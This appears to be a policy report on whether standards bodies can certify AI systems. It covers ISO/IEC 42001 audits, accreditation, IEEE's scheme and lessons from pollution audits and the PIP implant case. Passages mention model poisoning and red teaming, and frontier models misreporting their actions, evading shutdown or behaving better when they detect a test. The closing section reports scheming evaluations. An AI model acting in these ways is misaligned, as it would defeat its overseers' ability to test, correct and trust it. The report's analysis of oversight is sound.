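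Some of SC 42's current projects come closer to addressing these dangers. China is leading work on guidance for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models (corrupting them through tampering). 王 and 曹 (2026) reported in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* on 24 November that China and other countries were drafting it. Another project covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It will offer guidance on planning and carrying out such attacks, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from ISS, the Serbian standards body.

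TS 42119-8 may be more useful to a certifier because it will contain requirements. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore proposed it in April to make the results of benchmarks and red teaming comparable. According to ISO, it covers safety as part of the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text. An AI agent that runs software and spends money can do harm without writing anything objectionable, so it would need other tests.

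Loss of control has the least coverage. SC 42 has published a specification on the controllability of automated systems, which covers observing a system's state and transferring control between parties. That suits a car that returns control to its driver. People worry that a frontier model might misreport what it is doing or work around an attempt to stop it, and a handover procedure would do little to prevent either.

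Deception also makes test results hard to trust. A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, unlike a kettle, which leaks the same current in a laboratory as in a kitchen. A model could therefore pass because it is safe or because it detected the test.

Even with an honest model, testing has a statistical limit. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Over 100 million similar requests, that rate would still allow up to 100,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that real attackers behave like the testers, but real attackers will keep trying whatever works.

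Anyone setting a pass mark for a dangerous capability would also have to relate test scores to the chance of harm. If a model correctly answers 60 per cent of a set of difficult virology questions, it is very hard to say how much this raises the chance of a biological attack, which depends on much besides knowledge.

Government specialists are still working out how to run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an international network of public institutes completed its first guidance on best practice in AI evaluation. At their meeting in Seoul, the members were still discussing how to evaluate agents. Countries are unlikely to agree on a pass mark until they agree on how to run the test and report the result.

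Pass marks are therefore possible now for a narrow system such as the hiring model, if someone is willing to make the value judgement. For frontier models, test scores can reasonably serve as a warning. A standard could require developers to add safeguards or delay release if a model scores above a certain level, and its writers could set that level cautiously without knowing the exact risk. But a score below that level would not justify certifying the model as safe.

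### The case for certifying the process

Because pass marks are so hard to set, a process standard has more advantages than the hiring example suggests. The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 are the same for a hospital, a bank and an arms manufacturer. Product standards would need separate definitions, test data and limits for emergency triage, credit scoring and job applications, and many uses of AI would have no standard for years.

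Process requirements also stay relevant longer than tests. When ISO and IEC published 42001, most people knew generative AI as a chatbot, but the standard's requirement to reassess risks after a significant change applies equally to a company that now runs hundreds of agents.

A process can also catch problems that appear after a test, for example when the developer updates the model. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to keep monitoring and to correct what goes wrong. The control on reporting concerns could be particularly valuable at a frontier developer, since an employee may notice a danger that outside testers have missed. Annex B recommends that the reporting channel allow anonymity and protect people from reprisals, but this is guidance, so an auditor cannot insist on it.

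The serious objection is that the firm largely sets the criteria it is audited against. A careful firm and a reckless one can both have tidy records, and a customer cannot tell from the certificate which is which. Adding more controls to Annex A would not fix this, because the firm could still decide which ones it needed and how much risk to accept.

A regulator could fix part of this problem without changing the standard, which already requires an organisation to identify the requirements of regulators and other interested parties and to commit in its AI policy to meeting those that apply. If the law said that a hiring model must not wrongly reject more than 15 per cent of qualified applicants in any group, the firm with the 25 per cent limit would have to explain that limit at its next audit. The European Union has chosen a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, written around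 the duties in its AI Act. In either case, the auditor mainly checks whether the firm has a working procedure for meeting the limit. Someone still has to run the applications through the model and count the women it wrongly rejects to find out whether it meets the limit.

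## How a certificate is issued and who checks the certifier

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier audits the holder every year. The firm that sells the hiring model can illustrate how a company gets and keeps a certificate.

### From application to renewal

The firm applies to a certifier, describes its AI systems and proposes which parts of its business the certificate should cover. The certifier then works out whether it has auditors who understand this kind of AI and how many days they will need. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, sets the general rules for this work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for audits of AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

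JSA's *JIS Q42006*, the Japanese version of the new standard, requires each auditor to have university-level education or training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. Individual auditors don't have to know every branch of AI if the team as a whole can cover what the client does. The team leader should have taken part in three earlier ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so when the rule appeared, so three information security audits are accepted instead for up to two years from 2026. The person leading the hiring firm's audit may therefore never have audited an AI management system.

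The certifier must also be independent of the firm. It may not advise the firm on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out the firm's internal audits, whatever they are called. It may run public training courses. During the audit it may point out where the firm could improve, but it may not propose a specific solution.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability (the firm's choice of controls) and the other management system documents to judge whether the firm is ready for a full audit. The certifier reviews their report before starting the second stage.

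In the second stage, the auditors check whether the staff do what the documents describe. They usually visit the firm, but the certifier may allow a remote audit if it has first analysed the risks. The auditors interview people and follow a sample of records. For example, they might take a complaint from a rejected applicant and check who received it, what that person did and whether the firm reconsidered its risk assessment. JSA's text requires the audit team to be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone back to the part of the management system that should have prevented it.

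Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. For example, never carrying out planned impact assessments would be major, while a missing signature on one assessment would be minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

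The yearly visits that follow, called surveillance audits, are shorter and cover only part of the system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Before the three years are up, the certifier audits the whole system again and decides whether to renew the certificate.

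A yearly visit suits a management system better than it suits an AI model, which the firm may replace several times between visits. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) set up a group of accreditors, certifiers and researchers to study the problem. AISI's *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026) concludes that one-off assessments cannot keep up with continually changing systems, and that a management certificate alone does not show that an organisation governs its AI well enough. When a service depends on several companies, the usual practice of assessing organisations, products and people separately can also miss problems that arise between them.

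### What the auditor sees and what the buyer reads

The auditors would see from the firm's records that the hiring model has a high error rate for qualified women, but their job is to check whether the firm followed its own procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an audit aims to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the firm chose its controls on the basis of its risk assessment, and whether it is meeting its own objectives. The auditors can pursue all three aims without running the model.

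Auditors may not see everything in the client's records. Before the audit, the certifier asks the client which information it considers too confidential to share, and JSA gives source code and raw data as examples. The certifier then decides whether it can audit properly without that material. If it can't, the audit doesn't start until the client arranges access. For a frontier developer, the confidential material could include training data and the details of dangerous-capability tests, which an outsider would most want to check. The rule gives the certifier a good reason to insist on access, but the client pays the certifier and can switch to another one.

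The certificate has to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and make clear that it does not entitle the firm to put a label on its products. A careful buyer would ask for the statement, because two certificates can look alike even when one firm has adopted nearly all 38 controls and the other has left out a dozen. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the firm to publish the statement.

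A narrow scope is easier to miss. Suppose the hiring firm also sells software that scores applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, and leaves that division out of its application. It can truthfully advertise its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an employer who buys the video software may assume that the certificate covers it. ISO/IEC 42006 offers some protection by requiring the certifier to make sure that the scope includes all the important processes and risks related to the AI systems, and that the firm's risk assessment covers shared facilities and other links to activities outside the scope. The firm could hardly certify the hiring model while excluding the team that prepares its data, but it is normal for a certificate to cover only one product line.

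AWS's original certificate covered four services, Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, but not its facial recognition service, Rekognition. Bedrock also gives customers access to models trained by other companies, and an audit of how AWS manages Bedrock doesn't cover how those models were trained. Salesforce's *ISO 42001* names the company's AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. Atalayar's *Iberdrola España, a pioneer in certifying its Artificial Intelligence Management System* reports that the Spanish certifier AENOR certified two subsidiaries of the energy company Iberdrola España. All three companies openly state the scope of their certificates, but a buyer who sees only a logo on a sales slide won't know what the certificate covers.

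### The bodies above the certifier

Different standards apply to the assessors depending on what they assess.

| Assessor | What it assesses | Standard the assessor has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier of management systems | How an organisation runs its processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI |
| Certifier of products | A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Laboratory | Samples or systems, by testing | ISO/IEC 17025 |
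| Accreditation body | Certifiers and laboratories | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The hiring firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involves only the first and last rows. If a law or a large customer set a limit on wrongful rejections, a laboratory could run the 2,000 applications through the model and report the error rates. A product certifier could then compare those rates with the limit. ISO/IEC 42006 allows the product certifier to use an existing management certificate, so nobody has to audit the same procedures twice.

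National accreditation bodies check the certifiers and laboratories. In Italy, for example, the national body Accredia accredited CSQA to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and CSQA then issued one to SMI Group. An accreditor reviews a certifier's procedures and staff qualifications, and sends assessors to watch some of its audits. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation of a certifier that does poor work.

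An accreditor can watch only a small share of those audits. Accredia spent 22,402 assessment days on 2,398 bodies and laboratories in 2025, a little over nine days each, while more than 100,000 Italian companies held accredited management certificates (Accredia, 2026). According to *Introduzione e Global Accreditation* (Riva, 2026), Accredia also only says whether a certifier is accredited. It does not say whether a certificate is valid for a public tender or interpret European law. Riva asks whether a body with the powers of a public authority would also have to look at how certifiers behave outside their accredited work.

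Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI) links the national accreditors. It began work on 1 January 2026 through the merger of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt with certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), according to CertBetter's *Industry News*. Accreditors that join its recognition arrangement let peers from other countries evaluate them and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, but the arrangement does not bind governments.

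Certifiers can already work across borders within this system. ANAB, the American accreditation body, has accredited the German certifier DQS for ISO/IEC 42001, according to DQS's *The first internationally recognized AI management system*. The British and Dutch bodies have both accredited BSI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*.

Early certificates rested on weaker checks of the certifier. AWS announced its certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the body that accredited its certifier had no international standard for what an AI auditor should know. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says certifiers must now comply with the standard, and calls AI management a "new certification market". An auditor writing for CertBetter, who has 13 years' experience auditing against ISO standards, has never seen a less mature market,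 with certifiers still seeking accreditation and consultants still working out what to charge.

Anyone can print a certificate, so buyers also need a way to recognise fakes. In October 2023, IAF published a rule requiring accredited certifiers to upload their management system certificates to a public database, CertSearch. Certifiers added more than 1.4 million in the following year (IAF, 2025). *Elevating Quality Infrastructure for Sustainable Development*, from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), gives a total of 2.7 million certificates, including expired ones, from 2,364 certifiers.

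Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule. Its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* tells German certifiers that they need not take part and warns that storing certificate data outside the EU may be unlawful. An employer who can't find a German supplier's certificate in CertSearch therefore can't conclude that it is a forgery. This dispute was over a list of certificates, about the least sensitive information in the system. Accreditors would presumably find it harder to agree on sharing safety test results.

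### What ISO/IEC 42007 would add

Even a fully accredited laboratory and product certifier could not yet certify the hiring model, because they have no certification scheme to follow. ISO/IEC 42007, still a draft, is meant to help people write such schemes.

ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) is the version that accompanied the original proposal, and the working group may have changed it considerably since. It addresses "scheme owners", which could be governments, industry associations, large buyers, consumer groups or certifiers. It guides them through the decisions in order and points to existing standards for each kind of assessor. It also urges them to check for an existing scheme before starting another, since overlapping certificates cost developers money and confuse buyers.

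The owner still has to make the difficult choices.

| The scheme owner decides | For the hiring model |
|---|---|
| What exactly to certify | One version of the model, or the whole service with its later versions |
| Which properties matter | Accuracy and fairness, and perhaps privacy and explainability |
| What the system has to achieve | The largest share of qualified applicants it may wrongly reject |
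| Which evidence counts | A laboratory's tests only, or the firm's own results as well |
| How deeply to assess | More testing for a model that rejects people without human review |
| What happens after a change | Which updates require a new test |

The 2024 draft lists 25 properties an owner can choose from, including safety, controllability and truthfulness. Some commenters objected that assessing a system for all of them would take far too long. The drafters replied that they expected a scheme to use only a few, and that the list was mainly meant to give each property an agreed name and meaning. They also intended to drop any property that nobody could describe in measurable terms. That rule is sensible for a certifier, but the properties people most want from a frontier model are among the hardest to measure. If the rule removes them from the list, a developer could obtain a certificate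 for accuracy and availability that has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

The drafters disagreed about how much a scheme should rely on ISO/IEC 42001. Some favoured a "joint certification" of the AI system and its developer's management. Others replied that product certification often already includes a check on the manufacturer's management, so a new name would only cause confusion. A third group did not want to rely on management certificates at all, because the certified organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks. Another complaint was that the text gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, given that the EU's AI Act sets its own requirements.

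For the hiring model, a joint certificate looks better than either half alone. The test would catch the model's high error rate for women at assessment, and the management system would give the firm a procedure for noticing if an update reintroduced it. The third group's objection is a good reason not to accept a management certificate in place of a test, but a weaker reason to ignore how the firm handles updates.

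Under the draft, owners should also include the legal requirements of every place where the system will be used, and a certificate should name the jurisdictions it covers. A scheme for models used in hiring in Europe, Japan and the United States might therefore need three sets of requirements. Japan AISI thinks assessors are unlikely to use ISO/IEC 42007 directly and expects them to combine it with SC 42's other standards on testing and measurement. The institute's group has begun working through an example, a Japanese-led project on human-machine teams, to find out what an assessment would involve.

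### IEEE as author and certifier

IEEE already has a certification scheme for AI products, called CertifAIEd, and both sets the criteria and authorises the assessors. It also offers a professional certificate for individuals under the same name, and courses on ethical system design and on buying AI responsibly. An engineer could take an IEEE course, earn the professional certificate and then prepare a product for IEEE's mark.

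This creates a possible conflict of interest. A certification programme needs customers, and strict criteria put some of them off. If too many products failed, IEEE could relax the criteria, or interpret them generously, without persuading anyone else. ISO has less reason to do so because it issues no certificates, although it earns money when more companies buy its standards.

The separation is less clear among ISO's members. BSI represents Britain in ISO, sells the British edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and certifies companies against it. It therefore has a commercial interest in a standard that many firms will want and can pass. But BSI has only one vote in SC 42, and the British or Dutch accreditor could withdraw its accreditation if its audits were poor. The main worry about IEEE is that it controls both the criteria and which assessors may apply them.

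The arrangement has advantages. IEEE can revise its criteria without waiting for dozens of countries to vote, and it can insist that all its assessors interpret them in the same way. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 compete with one another, so a developer can look for a more lenient one. IEEE also risks its professional reputation if a product with its mark turns out to be badly biased. Combining the roles is not unusual, since the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 includes certifiers among the possible scheme owners. The training courses would not be a problem in themselves, because even ISO/IEC 42006 lets certifiers teach general courses open to the public.

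Accreditation against ISO/IEC 17065 would address much of the conflict, because an outside body would examine how IEEE and its assessors reach their decisions. To judge whether the criteria are strict enough, buyers would still need to see which criteria were applied to each product and how many products failed.

### How many certificates exist and who holds them

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted more than 3.28 million valid management certificates at the end of 2025, covering over 5.25 million sites. It included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. ISO 9001, on quality management, had the most certificates (1,611,729), followed by the standards for environmental management (739,390) and workplace safety (599,532).

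The other standards in the survey have only about 330,000 certificates between them. The smaller standards in the previous year's survey had about 271,000, according to Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). Unless some of those standards have lost certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 can account for at most about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. Its share is probably much smaller, because the three largest standards each grew by about a tenth during the year and the others are likely to have grown too.

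The survey measures growth only roughly. Global STD reports 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates in 2023 and 1,474,118 in 2024. Companies can hardly have adopted a decades-old standard that quickly, so most of the increase presumably came from changes in which certifiers reported their figures. The survey also omits certificates from unaccredited certifiers. APMG, which ran an unaccredited scheme, pointed out that the true number was therefore higher.

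China holds the most certificates for the older standards. In 2024 it had 651,851 ISO 9001 certificates, or 44 per cent of the total, and Italy came second with 101,426, according to UNE (2025), the Spanish standards body. The companies that have publicised an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate include American cloud providers, two Spanish energy suppliers, an Italian group and a South Korean maker of biometric readers. But press releases in English are a poor guide to where certificates are held, and China could well lead in ISO/IEC 42001 too.

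Several large AI developers hold a certificate. AI CERTs, a training company, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security firm Darktrace. It reports that certifiers have more work than they can easily handle and that cloud customers now ask suppliers for proof of compliance. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to apply even where no law requires it. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* adds IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Singapore's Changi Airport. It dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025 and calls it the first, but AWS had announced its own two months earlier.

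Anthropic's certificate is the most relevant to whether standards bodies could certify frontier models, because Anthropic develops such models. The company obtained it six months before ISO/IEC 42006 set out what an auditor of AI management should know. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would come up for renewal in January 2028, long after Anthropic had replaced the models it was selling at the first audit.

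## Whether third-party certification has worked in other fields

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured whether certified developers cause less harm. In fields where certification is older, researchers have compared auditors' reports with independent measurements, and certified firms with uncertified ones. Courts have also decided what certifiers should have noticed.

### Who pays the auditor

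Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. At first each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers do now. The state's safeguards resembled today's rules for AI certifiers. Audit team members needed relevant degrees, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

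Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
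2. The auditor's fee came from a central fund. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and late in the second year the colleges took measurements at some of them too. Auditors had reported about 84 per cent of readings at those plants as within the legal limits, but only 56 per cent of the colleges' readings were. The difference was largest for airborne particles, where the auditors reported 93 per cent of plants within the limit and the colleges found 41 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit.

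Low fees explain much of this. Under the old system a plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000. An honest auditor would have lost money, and probably lost the client too if the figures were bad. It was cheaper and safer to report a number slightly below the limit. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and gave them only a cursory review, so the audits gave plants little reason to pollute less.

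Under the new system, a plant could no longer replace a strict auditor, the fee covered the cost of measuring, and a college might expose an invented figure a few days later. The gap between the compliance rates that auditors and colleges reported fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms joining the experiment.

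The plants then reduced their pollution, by an average of 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' own research centre. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Water pollution clearly fell, but the change in air pollution and the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the legal limits were both small enough to be chance. This pattern fits the regulator's behaviour, since it saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest reports reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them.

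Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, rechecks give auditors only a weak incentive if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a plant can get round a fixed fee with a bribe if nobody rechecks the audit. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparison group for the bonus. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

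Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, and the plants pay a fixed fee. Evidently, the audited company can still pay for the audit, provided it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

Credit ratings provide similar evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

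### Whether certified firms are better firms

The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly examines procedures. ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is a closer parallel. It requires a company to commit to obeying environmental law, but the company can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compares 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, of which 151 held an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. It measures the share of 2000 and 2001 that each facility spent out of compliance. Regulators determined compliance, so the measure is more reliable than a company's own figures. The certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent.

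Such a comparison can suffer from selection bias because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. If well-run companies are more likely to apply, certified companies will look better than the rest even if certification changes nothing. Certification can also look less effective than it is if companies in trouble with the regulator apply to repair their reputations. In this study, facilities with mixed compliance records were the most likely to join, and those that were always or never in compliance were the least likely.

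To correct for this, Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, using its past violations, inspections, emissions, size and other characteristics. They estimated the effect of the certificate after allowing for that likelihood. By this estimate, certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year.

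The corrected effect is seven times the raw difference, so most of it comes from the statistical model. The model assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek a certificate. The result held when the authors relaxed this assumption, but it then depended on assumptions about the model's mathematical form. The margin of error is also wide, from about 1 to 14 percentage points. The study is fair evidence that ISO 14001 improved compliance, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the size of the improvement.

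Prakash and Potoski later reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), finding that companies with ISO 14001 also pollute less on average. This isn't independent confirmation, since the same two people did both studies. Results for similar programmes vary. King and Lenox found in 2000 that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own environmental management programme, had not improved its members' emissions. The programme did not require outside certification at the time. Prakash and Potoski suspect that the outside audit helps to explain why ISO 14001 did better, although they have no direct evidence. They also don't claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker.

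ISO 9001, the quality management standard, has much less to do with safety, but some evidence exists about its effects on workers. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Those that survived grew faster and raised average earnings more. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

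Matching accounts for differences that researchers can observe, such as size and industry, but it can't fully account for ambition. A company that plans to expand may get certified because its new customers insist on it, and it might have grown without the certificate. The results for injuries are less open to this objection, but they are much weaker. For AI, this probably means that a management certificate can be a sign of a well-run business without doing much for safety.

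### The breast implants that TÜV certified

Averages across hundreds of companies are also a poor guide to rare and serious failures. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world until 2010. EU law required a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, to approve the company's procedures before it could sell the implants. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for this.

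TÜV had to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and check from time to time that PIP still followed the system. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, report that TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and approved PIP every time. It never physically inspected an implant or audited PIP's business records.

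From about 2000, PIP filled some of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. It kept these purchases out of its records and falsified invoices to show that it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. The French regulator received information about possible problems in 2009, and investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants, which early studies found were more likely to rupture than others. A woman had to have her implants removed to find out which gel they contained.

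A simple product test would probably have exposed the fraud. If half the implants contained industrial gel, a random sample of five would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. TÜV would have had to choose the sample itself, because PIP could otherwise have handed over five good ones.

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many of the women sued TÜV instead. The German courts rejected the claim of one patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. An appeal court held in 2014 that certification was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products, and that TÜV therefore owed her no duty of care. It added that the fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV to have discovered with the powers it had.

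Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, what the law required of TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also found that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine when patients could claim damages.

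In 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV and ordered some 1,700 women to repay compensation. France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018 and held that "vigilance" was an obligation (Medical Xpress, 2018). According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the court reasoned that proper surveillance could have shown TÜV that PIP's purchases of approved gel bore no relation to the number of implants it sold.

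The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) then found TÜV liable in another of the cases, and said it was the first appeal court to do so. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to pay each woman €3,000. Later that year the Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Cour de cassation, the highest court, heard the Aix case in March 2023. It confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, and partly overturned lower courts' limits on liability, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. A month before that hearing, the court in Aix had awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

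The German and French courts disagreed about how easy the fraud was to detect. The French view is less obviously right than it sounds, because the invoices were falsified and a quick check of the records might have turned up nothing wrong. But TÜV never audited those records, so nobody knows whether it would have spotted the false invoices. The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to the manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years.

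A dishonest AI developer could similarly give the assessor one version of a model and sell another. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who doesn't run the model would have little chance of noticing.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires audits of one of the easier kinds of AI to test, software that screens job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses this software must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The law doesn't set a pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using software with bad results.

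The hiring model described earlier would look acceptable in such a summary. It selects men and women at similar rates, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure how often it wrongly rejects qualified applicants.

Few employers have published audits or the notices that the law requires them to give applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

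Many of the other employers may have done nothing wrong. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, believes the law doesn't cover its software, or is breaking the law. An employer with poor audit results also has a reason not to publish them, because they could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

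New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The law left employers to decide whether they needed an audit and the city rarely checked, so better auditors would not have solved this problem.

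### How AI certification compares

The table sets the usual arrangements for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate beside the other cases.

| Condition | Gujarat's experiment | TÜV and PIP | New York | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client can't choose the assessor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Someone else repeats part of the work | Yes, a fifth of readings | No | No | No, but accreditors watch some audits |
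| Some checks come without warning | Yes, the rechecks | No | Not required | Only in special cases, such as after a complaint |
| Careless work costs the assessor money | Yes, through lower pay | Yes, after years in court | Not under this law | Possibly, through lost accreditation or a lawsuit |
| An authority acts on bad results | Yes | Yes, once it learned of the fraud | Rarely | Only if a law or a customer requires the certificate |

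An accreditor who watches an audit is a weaker safeguard than the colleges were in Gujarat, because the certifier knows about the observation and can be unusually careful that day. The colleges came back later and compared their own figures with the auditor's.

Rechecks would be fairly easy to add for a narrow AI product. A second laboratory could run the same 2,000 applications through the hiring model and should get nearly identical error rates, so a large discrepancy would be suspicious. Rechecking a management audit is harder, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate. With a frontier model, a second team might find a dangerous answer that the first team missed simply because the two teams tried different prompts.

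Unannounced tests may be easier for AI than for factories. A laboratory could buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and test it without telling the developer. The developer could not prepare a special version for the test, and the model's inputs would contain fewer signs that it was being tested. This works only for models already on sale, so it can't replace testing before release.

Random assignment would be the hardest to introduce. Few auditors know AI well, and developers will not want to show their secrets to an auditor they did not choose. Gujarat's experience is mildly encouraging on the supply of auditors, since more volunteered than the experiment needed once the fee covered the work. But the law required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit, whereas a developer seeking a voluntary certificate can switch certifiers or go without a certificate if it dislikes the auditor it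 is assigned. IEEE could assign assessors for its own certificate, but it would risk losing customers. Only a government could impose random assignment on every developer in a country.

Liability also has limits. The French courts could hold TÜV responsible partly because EU law had given it a role in protecting patients, and people harmed by an AI system with a voluntary certificate might have a weaker claim. A certifier can pay a few thousand euros to each of several thousand people, or insure itself against having to. But if a frontier model contributed to a disaster, the damages could exceed everything the certifier owned, and any amount beyond that would not add to the deterrent because the firm could not pay it.

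## Who assesses frontier models now

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can certify a frontier developer without running any of its models. The assessors who do run them mostly work outside the certification system, in government institutes and specialist research organisations. They have no agreed pass mark and no accreditor, but some of them examine far more of a model than a certifier does.

### What an assessment involves

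Capability tests measure what a model can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, outside teams tested how well it could work alone for long periods, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyber attacks, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*.

Such tests have to be hard enough to reach the model's limits. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American nonprofit, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which was not yet on sale, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model still failed some tasks, but it solved others that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The test results alone did not settle the question, so METR also relied on the trend in earlier models and a little extra information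 from Anthropic.

Behaviour tests examine what a model tends to do. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, specialises in testing for scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. Its *Scheming research* describes 2024 tests of six frontier models, several of which could scheme when testers strongly pushed them towards a goal. In July 2026 Apollo reported on deception, scheming and sabotage in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and compared it with pre-release versions.

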